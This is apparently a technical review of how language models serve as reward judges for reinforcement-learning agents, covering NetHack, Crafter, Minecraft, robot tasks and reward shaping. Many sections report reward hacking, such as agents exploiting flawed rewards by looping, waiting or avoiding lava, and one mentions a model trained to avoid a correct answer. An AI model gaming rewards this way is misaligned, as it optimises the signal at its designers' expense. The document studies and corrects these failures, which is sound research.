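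In the staircase tasks, the agent gets a single reward of 50 for reaching a certain dungeon level. For the second level, agents with the intrinsic reward learned fastest, but RND eventually reached a higher success rate. For the third and fourth levels, both RND and training on the task's reward alone stayed at zero. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone made substantial progress, and those trained on both rewards made more. Some other exploration methods also made gains on the fourth-level task, but only with the task's reward. On a still harder task, finding a character called the Oracle, agents trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games, mostly because they learned to hallucinate the Oracle. The section on exploited rewards covers this case.

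On the third-level staircase task, agents succeeded more often as the judge grew from 7 to 13 and then to 70 billion parameters. The comparison covers only one family of 2023 models, but it suggests that better judges would improve agents further.

Changing one sentence of the prompt was enough to steer the agent. Klissarov and colleagues trained three agents whose judges were given different advice, and compared each with an agent whose judge was given none. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

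| What the judge should prefer | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Players who collect gold, without fighting or descending | Gold collected | +106% (64% to 157%) |
| Players who descend, without fighting or collecting gold | Levels descended | +17% (9% to 26%) |
| Players who fight, without collecting gold or descending | Monsters killed | +150% (140% to 161%) |

The reward models changed accordingly. With the advice about fighting, messages about attacking the player's own dog rose in the ranking, although attacks on a pet had ranked near the bottom under the standard prompt. The judge applied the advice to every target, and the prompt made no exception for pets. Even a rewording that kept the meaning could change the agent's behaviour on the Oracle task.

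### Rewarding what usually leads to success

Many of the highest-scoring messages describe events that are useful only because of what may follow, such as opening a door ("The door opens"), finding a hidden passage, or moving a boulder out of the way. Klissarov and colleagues call these rewards anticipatory, because the agent gets them before anyone knows whether the event will lead to anything. An agent trained to collect gold also got higher rewards for messages about doors, presumably because gold may lie in the next room.

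Anticipatory rewards make credit assignment easier. In the locked-chest game, the player cannot win without the key, but the game gives no reward for taking it. If the judge ranks a message about picking up the key above one about an empty room, the agent gets a reward three turns earlier. The agent no longer has to win by luck before it can learn that the key is useful.

Klissarov and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent had to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. The reward model gave high rewards for taking the key and opening the door. An agent trained on these rewards learned to reach the goal in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal. In Wordle, the reward model's scores matched the value function of a nearly perfect player almost exactly. The model had learned roughly how promising each situation was, although the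 judge had only compared pairs.

A score of this kind can still reward the wrong behaviour. The reward for opening a door is the same whether the room beyond is useful or empty, and an agent may earn more reward by visiting promising situations than by finishing the task. One remedy, explained in the section on sparse rewards, is to reward changes in the score. The Motif reward model also scored some messages oddly. It tended to give longer messages higher scores, and "It's a wall" was among the messages it scored highest.

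### Why comparisons, and when they fail

A language model could instead score each situation directly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that such direct answers may detect success reliably but often lack the detail to rank a situation against alternatives. In a pairwise comparison, the model has a second situation to judge the first against.

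Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested direct comparisons against scores from 0 to 10, using two recent judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and its smaller version, Flash-Lite, on descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. Direct comparisons agreed with the true order about 65% of the time, and scores about 56%. The scores did worse partly because they clustered at a few values. Flash gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and another 274 a 0, so half of the pairs Yu derived from its scores were ties.

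When the two outcomes were nearly equal, both comparisons and scores did little better than chance. This is a particular problem early in training, when most attempts fail in similar ways. Yu used Flash-Lite's rankings to train agents to land on the left half of the pad, which the usual reward does not require. Nearly all the flights that did not crash ended on the left, but only 27% of flights landed, compared with 92% for agents that learned from error-free comparisons.

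Yu's agents learned directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. A reward model is useful when a judge is too slow or expensive to consult during training, but it can lose information. Using error-free comparisons, Yu trained agents with and without a reward model in four environments, and the results were similar in three. In the landing task, the reward model reproduced only 70% of the comparisons, and agents trained with it reached an average return of 205, against 262 for those that learned directly. A sum of per-step scores could not fully account for which flight was better.

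The judge also needs information about the agent's goal. Llama 2 could describe the goal of NetHack without being told it, which is why it worked without advice. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tests Motif in a different environment, with a version of DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The judge wasn't given the goal and wrongly treated it as reaching a particular place. The reward model predicted the judge's preferences on new pairs with 50.2% accuracy, no better than chance, so its scores gave the agent nothing to learn from.

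Researchers also use pairwise comparisons to train language models as agents. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes a judge that reads two complete attempts at the same task, including the reasoning and tool use. It sees each pair in both orders, because language models often favour whichever item comes first. A tournament of these comparisons ranks the attempts, and training uses the ranking instead of individual scores. The judge in *ArenaFlow* (2026) must also name the step that was pivotal to the winner's success, which gives a comparison of whole attempts some of the detail of step-by-step rewards.

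### A separate reward for each skill

A single reward for good play does not teach an agent to follow an instruction such as "find a shopkeeper and sell something". Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, divided NetHack into five skills and trained a separate reward model for each:

- **Discoverer:** explores the current level, fights monsters and collects items.
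- **Descender:** finds the stairs and goes down.
- **Ascender:** finds the stairs and goes up.
- **Merchant:** deals with shopkeepers without stealing.
- **Worshipper:** uses altars to find out whether items are cursed.

The judge, now Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs once for each skill, with a different sentence of advice each time. Messages alone no longer provided enough information, since "You kill the newt!" doesn't show whether the player is going up or down. The judge therefore also received the player's dungeon level and experience level, and the changes in the observation over the previous 100 steps. Without the player's statistics, performance fell to about 30% of its full level, and leaving out the changes reduced it by a similar amount.

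The researchers also restricted rewards to the top 15% of scores for most skills and the top 5% for the Discoverer. They counted repetitions over the last 20 steps instead of the whole episode, which makes the method easier to use where long counts are impractical.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, wrote short programs that determined when each skill could start, when it should stop and which one to use next. During training, the agent switched between skills within the same game. This mattered because an agent has to explore and use stairs before it can find a shop. When Klissarov and colleagues trained one skill per game, most skills failed to improve. When they trained all five in the same game, the agent learned the simple ones first and used them to reach places where it could practise the others.

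A user gives the finished agent a new task by describing it in words, and the large model writes a new program that combines the skills. The agent needs no further training. The table compares this agent with a Motif agent trained separately for each task, and with an agent that learned from the actual task reward plus the game score.

| Place to reach | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and game score |
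|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon | 46% | 9% | 3% |
| Delphi, the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7% | 0% | 0% |

It also averaged 0.66 transactions with shopkeepers, compared with 0.08 for Motif. On three tasks with several stages, it succeeded in 7% to 25% of games, while Motif never succeeded. One of these tasks required the agent to visit the Gnomish Mines, wait until it was hungry, eat there and then travel to Delphi.

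Part of this advantage came from the researchers, who both chose the skills and designed the tasks. A Merchant skill, for example, obviously helps in a test of trading. To check whether this extra knowledge explained the result, they added all of it to the Motif judge's prompt, but the Motif agents did not improve. The division into skills therefore seems to matter more than the information itself. It also limits the agent to what it can do by combining its five skills.

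### Skills and rewards in 2026

Later work keeps the idea of separate skills but often replaces the learned rewards with code. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model 78 NetHack skills that people had written as programs, and the model chose among them during play. With these skills, GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games, compared with 3% when it had to choose every basic command.

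Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small language models, using the change in game score as the reward. After the same number of updates, one of them reached an average depth of 5.5 levels with the skills and 1.5 with basic commands. A single skill can carry out many commands, so the two versions did not necessarily play for the same number of turns. Even so, the experiment suggests that good skills can speed up learning without a reward from a judge. But people have to write those skills, while MaestroMotif learned its skills from short descriptions.

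Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, had a language model invent skills and write a reward program for each. Every program contains a success test and a list of requirements that point to earlier skills. The program for crafting a stone pickaxe, for example, first checks whether the agent has stone. If not, it switches to the skill for mining stone, which may in turn require a wooden pickaxe. The agent gets a reward for each skill it completes on the way, with larger rewards for skills it seldom completes. *CODE-SHARP* adds a new skill to its collection only if the agent's success rate on it rises by at least 5 percentage points during a trial period of training.

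In Craftax-Classic, a survival game about gathering materials and making tools, the resulting agents' median performance was six times that of earlier methods that also generated their own goals. In a larger version of the game, the language model produced about 90 skills on average. On four difficult tasks they had not practised, agents trained on these skills did at least as well as agents trained on the true rewards. The language model wrote and revised the programs between rounds of training, so the agent did not need to query it while playing. The method requires goals that a program can test, such as owning a pickaxe.

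## Direct scores, goal similarity and generated reward code

A judge can provide a reward at every step without comparing two situations. It can score or label each observation, suggest goals for the agent, or write a program that calculates the reward.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | A description of one observation | A number or label | The judge can rate a situation on its own and use the scale consistently |
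| Goal similarity | A description of the situation, then one of what the agent did | A number for how closely the event matches a suggested goal | The judge suggests goals that matter, and similar sentences describe similar events |
| Reward code | The task and the variables a program can read | A program that returns a reward after each action | Those variables reveal progress |

### Scoring each observation

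Text games often hint at how the player is doing. In *Fatal Island*, a player who jumps into a river reads about smashing into the ground and breaking both ankles, although the game attaches no reward to that description. Deshpande and Fleisig (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, turned such hints into rewards for TextWorld agents. A classifier read each description and gave it a polarity between −1 (bad) and 1 (good). The agent then received

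$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + 0.1 \times \text{polarity}$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the game's own reward.

Some of Deshpande and Fleisig's sentiment classifiers had been trained on film reviews. They also trained BERT, an early language model, on the text of 524 winning and 524 losing games. It gave winning games an average positive score of 0.73 and losing games 0.15. This gap may have little to do with sentiment, because the wins came from walkthroughs and the losses from an agent that played at random. BERT could therefore tell them apart by recognising text that only competent players reach. When they instead trained it on the chat of people playing text adventures together, which included remarks such as "yay!", the scores for wins and losses differed by less than 0.04.

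The rewards worked better when the researchers ignored polarities between −0.7 and 0.7, where the classifier was unsure. A multiplier much larger than 0.1 did harm, because the agent could collect pleasant descriptions instead of reaching the goal. Even 0.1 is safe only in short games, because the extra reward adds up each turn. It cannot exceed 0.4 in the four-turn locked-chest game, but it could reach 10 over 100 turns, while winning earns 1. The method helped only "under some conditions", and the tests used the same ten games as the training.

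Recent language models can score an agent's progress without examples of wins and losses. In their 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues gave a language model one description from a game and asked it to recall what it knew about the game, analyse the description and write a number from 0 to 5, with higher numbers for more progress. The agent received that number as its reward. The model has to apply the scale consistently thousands of times. If it gives a player with the key a 2 one time and a 3 another, the agent's reward changes even though its progress has not.

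Scores also bunch at a few values, which produced many ties in Yu's spacecraft test. Using a better judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did not solve this. It compared descriptions slightly more accurately than the smaller Flash-Lite but scored them slightly less accurately, because more of its scores were at the extremes. Its direct comparisons produced ties only 2.7% of the time. Both judges were only modestly accurate, partly because Yu checked their answers against a hand-written reward that included details missing from the stated goal.

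Kwon and colleagues suggested using the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" as a finer score. *RRC* (2026) reports that, when training language models, these probabilities tend to be very close to 0 or 1, so two responses of similar quality get almost the same reward even when the judge's verdicts are accurate. *RRC* instead uses the same kind of judge to compare responses with one another, which preserves their order.

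### Suggesting goals and measuring similarity

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) presents ELLM, a method that trains an agent without a set task. A language model suggests things worth doing, and as the agent explores, it earns a reward whenever it does something the model has just suggested.

They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The judge was Codex, an OpenAI model built for writing code. Its prompt listed the available verbs, described what the agent could see and asked, "What do you do?" A sensible answer near a tree would be to chop it. After the agent acted, a separate program, the captioner, described what had happened. A small language model then turned the caption $c$ and the suggested goal $g$ into lists of numbers, or vectors, written $E(c)$ and $E(g)$. Sentences with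 similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures this:

$$\Delta(c, g) = \frac{E(c) \cdot E(g)}{\|E(c)\| \, \|E(g)\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Real vectors have many more than two entries, but if the caption's vector were (3, 4) and the goal's were (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

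With $k$ suggestions, the reward depends on the closest one:

$$r = \begin{cases} \max_{i=1\dots k} \Delta(c, g_i) & \text{if this is above a threshold } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Du and colleagues also removed suggestions the agent had already carried out in the same episode. They found this step essential. Without it, an agent could earn the same reward repeatedly.

ELLM agents unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per episode. Methods that reward only novelty stayed below three, and an agent with exact rewards for a list of valid goals reached about nine. Around 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and possible. The rest did not fit the situation, made little sense or broke the rules of the game, such as building a house. Missing suggestions did more lasting damage than bad ones. Codex's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent never got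 a reward for making one. An agent in the locked-chest game would have the same problem if the judge suggested taking the key but never suggested unlocking the chest.

When the possible goals are known in advance, the language model can answer yes or no to each. Du and colleagues did this in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot tidies a room, by asking an early GPT model whether each object belonged in each place. The model rejected at least 87% of the wrong places but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones, depending on the room. The agents tidied best in the two rooms where the model accepted the right places most reliably. Some of the disagreements over placement were a matter of taste, such as whether a vase belongs on the living-room table.

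The captioner is another source of error. In most of the experiments it had access to the simulator's data, so its descriptions were correct. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on about 1,750 labelled examples. Its captions sometimes resembled a goal the agent had not achieved, so the agent got an unearned reward. Performance fell, but the agents still learned reasonably well.

### Writing a reward program

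A reward program can run millions of times without another query. This one, for the locked-chest game, adds two bonuses to the game's own reward:

```python
def reward_fn(text, reward, state):
    total = reward                  # 1 for a win, otherwise 0
    if "You take the key" in text and "key" not in state:
        total += 0.2
        state["key"] = True
    if "You unlock the chest" in text and "unlocked" not in state:
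        total += 0.3
        state["unlocked"] = True
    return total, state
```

Here `text` is the game's latest reply, and `state` is a memory that starts empty each episode, so the agent can earn each bonus only once per episode. The winning sequence earns 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 1, a total of 1.5.

A small change can make the program reward the wrong behavior. Suppose it gave 0.6 after every turn on which the player held the key and the chest was still locked. A player who took the key and then typed *look* three times would collect 2.4, while a winner would get 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 + 1 = 2.2. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this reward flooding in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. In one of their tasks, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A generated program gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

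One way to prevent such mistakes is to limit what the judge can write. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had people write the parts of the reward in advance:

$$R(s, a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target $\psi_i$, such as a certain body height, when it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The function $n_i$ turns that gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is its weight. GPT-4 first described the motion in words, using a template, and then filled in the targets and weights. The system managed 90% of 17 simulated robot tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills. A planner worked out the robot's movements from the reward on the spot, without training an agent, so a person could watch the result and ask for a correction.

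*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) removed the template and replaced the person with training runs. GPT-4 received the code that defines the environment's variables and a sentence about the task, then wrote 16 reward programs. The system trained an agent on each program that ran and kept the best program. It then gave GPT-4 a summary of how each part of the reward and the agent's task score had changed during training. If one part stayed flat, GPT-4 could rescale, rewrite or replace it. GPT-4 wrote 16 new versions, and the system repeated the cycle for five rounds.

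The reward programs generated in *Eureka* beat the designers' own rewards in 83% of 29 simulated robot environments. But *Eureka* needs a trusted score to pick the best program. On many of the tasks, this score was a simple test of success or failure, which the generated program turned into a dense reward. For a goal such as polite negotiation, someone would first have to supply such a test. Ma and colleagues also showed that GPT-4 could revise a reward using a person's written comments.

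Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, used failed episodes as the feedback in Minecraft. One GPT-4 prompt wrote the program, another reviewed it for errors, and a third read the last moments of failed episodes and suggested causes. To stop GPT-4 from fiddling with the size of the rewards, they let it choose only their signs:

$$R = \text{sgn}(\textit{sparse}) + 0.1 \times \text{sgn}(\textit{dense})$$

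The sparse part covers reaching the goal or dying, the dense part covers progress, and sgn turns any number into 1, 0 or −1.

The search for diamonds in Minecraft shows how correcting a reward program can create a new problem. The first program rewarded movement, so the agent paced back and forth. GPT-4 changed the program to reward visiting new places, but the agent kept dying in lava. The next version penalised having lava in view, so the agent learned to stare up or down, where it could not see any. Adding a rule about the angle of view made it turn left or right instead and continue searching. In the full task, which starts with gathering materials on the surface, the agent obtained a diamond in 36.5% of attempts.

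Testing each reward program by training an agent takes time. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, proposed CARD, which first checks a revised program on recorded episodes. Successful episodes should have a higher average reward per step than failed ones. If too few successful episodes meet this condition, CARD skips the training run and shows the language model two of the episodes. This check would catch the flooded locked-chest program, which gives an average of 0.55 per turn to the winner and 0.6 to the player who keeps looking around. But it needs at least one successful episode, which an agent with a very sparse reward may not have.

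CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks, with about 2% of *Eureka*'s language model usage. A third round of revision helped on a few hard tasks but clearly hurt on two others, perhaps because GPT-4 kept changing a reward that already worked.

### Does revising the program help?

Wang and colleagues tested revising reward programs, with at most four language model calls per program. On the key-and-door task, agents without extra rewards succeeded 2.3% of the time. Agents succeeded 58.3% of the time with a program that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt, 97.6% with up to three revisions, and 100% with a hand-written reward. On KeyCorridor, a harder task, agents succeeded 86.7% of the time with the revised programs and 29.2% with the hand-written reward.

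These figures overstate the benefit of revision, because the revision prompts contained a list of common mistakes that the first prompt lacked. When Wang and colleagues removed that list and all diagnoses, leaving only the success rate and average reward, revision reached 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but no diagnosis of the particular program, it reached 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from general warnings, which a researcher could include in the first prompt.

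In the next test, the first prompt included the warnings and a full description of the variables and actions, and the two results in each pair started from the same program.

| Model | Task | One attempt | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Key and door | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Key and door | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
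| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Key and door | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each row has only ten runs, and the results varied widely, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Testing several programs may work as well as diagnosing one. With the same four calls and the same amount of training, Wang and colleagues had Haiku write two programs, kept the better one and asked for two revisions based only on its results. This method reached 98.4% on the key-and-door task and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, slightly better than the diagnostic method, though the difference was again not significant. On the key-and-door task, they attributed about 96% of the variation between runs to which program the model had written, and almost none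 to chance in the agent's training. When results depend this much on the program, briefly testing several is a sensible precaution.

The automatic diagnoses also produced false alarms. One rule triggered a warning of reward hacking whenever the reward was high and the success rate was low. Simulated running tasks have no success test, so their success rate was always zero. The warning therefore appeared every time, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. Extra rewards can be worse than none even in simple tasks. In a small grid with lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with the original reward alone, 38.2% with a reward program generated in one attempt, and 54.4% with a revised program.

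### Four kinds of reward on the same tasks

Klissarov and colleagues compared direct scores, goal similarity, generated reward code and pairwise preferences in four environments: MiniWob, a set of short web tasks such as ticking the right boxes; Wordle; NetHack; and MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer. Llama 3 judged the text, and PaliGemma, a small model that reads images, judged the camera images from MetaWorld.

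Preferences did best overall and were the only method that worked in all four environments. Direct scores came close in MiniWob, where episodes are short and vary little, but fell far behind in NetHack. Similarity did worst. This is weak evidence against ELLM, because the similarity reward in this comparison was simpler. It measured how close each observation was to one fixed description of the goal, whereas ELLM suggests new goals as the situation changes and rewards each one once.

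Reward code depended on having symbolic features (variables with a clear meaning, such as the position of the robot's hand). In MetaWorld, Klissarov and colleagues varied the information and help they gave the language model.

| Method and model | Information about the scene | Extra help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, GPT-4o | Camera images | None | 0% |
| Code, GPT-4o | Camera images | Expert demonstration | 79% |
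| Code, GPT-4o | Robot's position data | None | 5% |
| Code, GPT-4o | Robot's position data | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% |
| Code, Llama 3 | Robot's position data | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% |
| Preferences, PaliGemma | Camera images | None | 72% |

With a strong model and enough help, reward code worked as well as preferences. Newer models write much better code than Llama 3, and Opus 5's results on the grid tasks suggest that a single attempt can now get good results. But those tasks gave the program variables such as the agent's position and what it was carrying, so they provide little evidence about environments that offer only images or free text.

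Agents trained on preferences also scored higher than agents trained on human-designed rewards, averaging 89.9 and 86.3 respectively across the four environments. The MetaWorld results in the preference average used a judge with additional training. With the original PaliGemma as the judge, agents had reached only 15% success on one task, sweeping an object into a hole. Training the judge on about 100 images with captions written by GPT-4o improved that result substantially.

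In Wordle, the preference-based rewards correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a nearly perfect player, which helps explain why preferences worked. This correlation depended on the language model having accurate information about the rules. It became very poor when Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, and adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored it.

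They also tested whether it would be simpler to have GPT-4o choose the actions itself, with worked examples and several rounds of self-criticism. It matched the preference-trained agents in MiniWob and did worse in the other three environments, although it was a stronger model than the judges. One likely reason is that the models understood the effects of actions poorly. They correctly predicted the next observation 65% of the time in MiniWob, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. This is the most dated part of the study, since GPT-6 Astra has now won a game of NetHack. A reward is still useful where a small agent must act quickly or with little compute, because the agent can play without a language model once trained.

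With the prompt against repetition that replaced Motif's count, performance in NetHack collapsed if Klissarov and colleagues collected all the preferences before training, probably because the improving agent reached situations unlike those the judge had compared. It collapsed just as badly if the reward depended only on the current observation. A message about finding a hidden door looks the same the first time and the fiftieth, so such a reward cannot discourage an agent from repeating it.

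## Why sparse rewards slow learning, and how to add dense ones without changing the goal

An agent that gets a reward only for winning the locked-chest game learns nothing until its first win. If it picks commands at random, each episode has a 1 in 625 chance of success, so the first win takes 625 episodes on average. Half of such agents win within 433 episodes, but 37% still have no win after 625.

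Now suppose the agent also gets a reward straight after each correct command. It then needs about 20 episodes on average, under these idealised assumptions:

- The reward is never wrong, and a command earns it only by continuing the winning sequence.
- The agent remembers every command that earned the reward and repeats it from then on.
- At the first point where it does not know the right command, it tries one of the five at random, and it learns nothing from the rest of that episode.

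Each of the four commands takes five tries on average, for a total of 20 episodes. An agent that never repeated a mistake would need about 12, compared with 313 if it were rewarded only for winning. A real agent would need more in both cases, because each policy-gradient update changes its action probabilities only slightly.

The gap grows quickly with the length of the solution. With $k$ commands to choose from and $n$ steps to get right, random play needs $k^n$ episodes on average, while the idealised agent with a reward for each step needs $kn$. For five commands and ten steps, that is about 9.8 million episodes compared with 50.

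A language model agent has an advantage because its training data included text about keys and chests. If it picked the right command half the time at every turn, it would win one episode in 16, which is often enough for it to start learning from a reward for winning alone.

### Groups with nothing to compare

With a win-or-lose reward, GRPO learns only from groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

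$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 625 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |

A random player of the locked-chest game would go through about 79 groups of eight, or 628 episodes, before the first useful group. Larger groups are more likely to contain a win, but each takes more episodes. The problem returns when the agent has nearly mastered a task, since most groups then contain only wins.

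Even in a group with both wins and losses, every losing attempt gets the same advantage. If one attempt in eight wins, an attempt that unlocked the chest and then wasted its last turn gets −0.38, and so does one that typed *look* four times. A score for partial progress would distinguish them. If each attempt earned one point for every opening command that matched the solution, 83% of a random player's groups would contain different scores.

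### Finer rewards for language models

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how the effect of a reward depends on what the agent can already do. They trained small language models to produce a particular film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. One version of the reward was nearly binary. An output without the exact quotation got 0, and an output with it got 1, less up to 0.5 for extra text. The other version gave credit for coming close:

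$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the target, and $n$ is the length of the longer text. If the target were "key", the output "keys" would need one deletion and score 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

They repeated the comparison with one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation. The binary reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117, and 0 for any other. For the graded reward, a judge model with 32 billion parameters read each finished attempt and marked which of five milestones it had reached. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and a correct answer earned 1. The values rose so that the agent would not stop at the easy milestones. An attempt that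 went round in circles without reaching the answer lost 0.3.

The table shows how often each model produced the quotation or solved the problem.

| Model | Task | Before training | After binary or nearly binary reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | Quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
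| Qwen3-8B | Quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Qwen2-7B produced the quotation by chance often enough to learn without partial credit, although its reward stayed flat for about 40 training steps before rising. The graded reward helped most where successes were rare but not absent. Clay and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's failure to its starting success rate of zero. That explanation seems incomplete for the graded reward, which should still have scored some wrong outputs higher than others.

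The graded rewards that Clay and colleagues call dense arrive only once, after the whole output, so both rewards are sparse as the term is used here. They differ in how many values they can take. Finer values can therefore help even when rewards do not become more frequent.

Partial credit also had drawbacks. Models that had first practised the quotation on examples reproduced it word for word less often with the graded reward, probably because a near match already earned almost full marks. The researchers had also trained one model to avoid the correct answer to the mathematics problem. With the graded reward, its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer can earn, but it never solved the problem.

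The jump from 3.9% to 92.2% is a result on a single problem, which was used for both training and testing. People who knew the solution wrote the milestones. Judging would be much harder if the judge had to work out the milestones itself.

### How a dense reward can change the goal

Suppose the locked-chest game lasts up to 20 turns and ends early if the chest opens. A judge scores the situation 0 at the start, 1 when the player has the key, 2 when the player has brought it to the chest, 3 when the chest is unlocked and 4 when it is open. After every turn, the agent receives the current score as a reward, plus 1 for a win.

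An agent that wins in four turns collects 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 11. An agent that unlocks the chest and then types *look* until time runs out collects 1 + 2 + 18 × 3 = 57. The best plan is to wait beside the unlocked chest and open it on the last turn, which collects 59. With no turn limit and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should never open the chest, because waiting forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and opening it is worth 5. The agent gains more by staying in a good situation than by finishing, even though a higher score always means more progress.

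Researchers met this problem long before language models. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen also gives a numerical example in which each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move forwards adds a bonus of 3. Moving forwards and then back gives a total reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. Subtracting another 3 for each move back makes the total −2, the same as without the bonus.

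### Rewarding changes in the score

That correction is an example of a general rule. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a researcher can add the following reward to a task without changing which policy is best:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation before an action, $s'$ is the situation after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor from the agent's return. The potential $\Phi$ can be any score of the situation, good or bad. Adding this term to the task's own reward is called potential-based shaping.

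The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an episode passes through the situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, and its return from the task's own rewards is $G$. With shaping, the return becomes

$$\begin{aligned} G' &= \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big[R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] \\ &= G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0) \end{aligned}$$

The sum telescopes, meaning that the two terms for each situation between the start and the end cancel. For instance, reaching $s_1$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount. The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because it has not acted yet. If the final situation has a potential of 0, shaping therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, including which is best, does not change.

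The result depends on several conditions:

- The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the agent's return.
- The potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends, including when time runs out.
- In a task that never ends, the discount factor must be below 1 and the potential must stay within fixed limits, so that $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to nothing.
- Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state, where no more rewards are available.

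In the 20-turn chest game without discounting, the quick winner now gets 1 for each of its first three commands. Opening the chest then earns 1 for the win and loses 3 because the potential drops from 3 to 0, for a total of 1. The agent that waits beside the unlocked chest also gets 1 for each of its first three commands, then nothing until time runs out, when it loses 3, for a total of 0. Both totals match the returns from the original game. The winning command has a negative reward, but an agent that waits loses the same 3 later and misses the 1 for winning.

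*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can make an agent prefer the wrong action when the final potential is not 0. In its example, one action ends the episode with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10, and another ends it with no reward in a state with potential 1,000. Ignoring the potential of the starting state, which affects both equally, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for the correct action and 1,000γ for the wrong one. The wrong action earns a higher total whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The same problem can occur when a researcher stops every episode after a fixed number of steps, because the final potential then depends on which state the agent is in when the episode stops.

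Ng and his co-authors also proved a partial converse. Any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may change the best policy unless the researcher knows something more about the task. Counting repetitions, as in Motif, may still prevent a particular loop, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every task.

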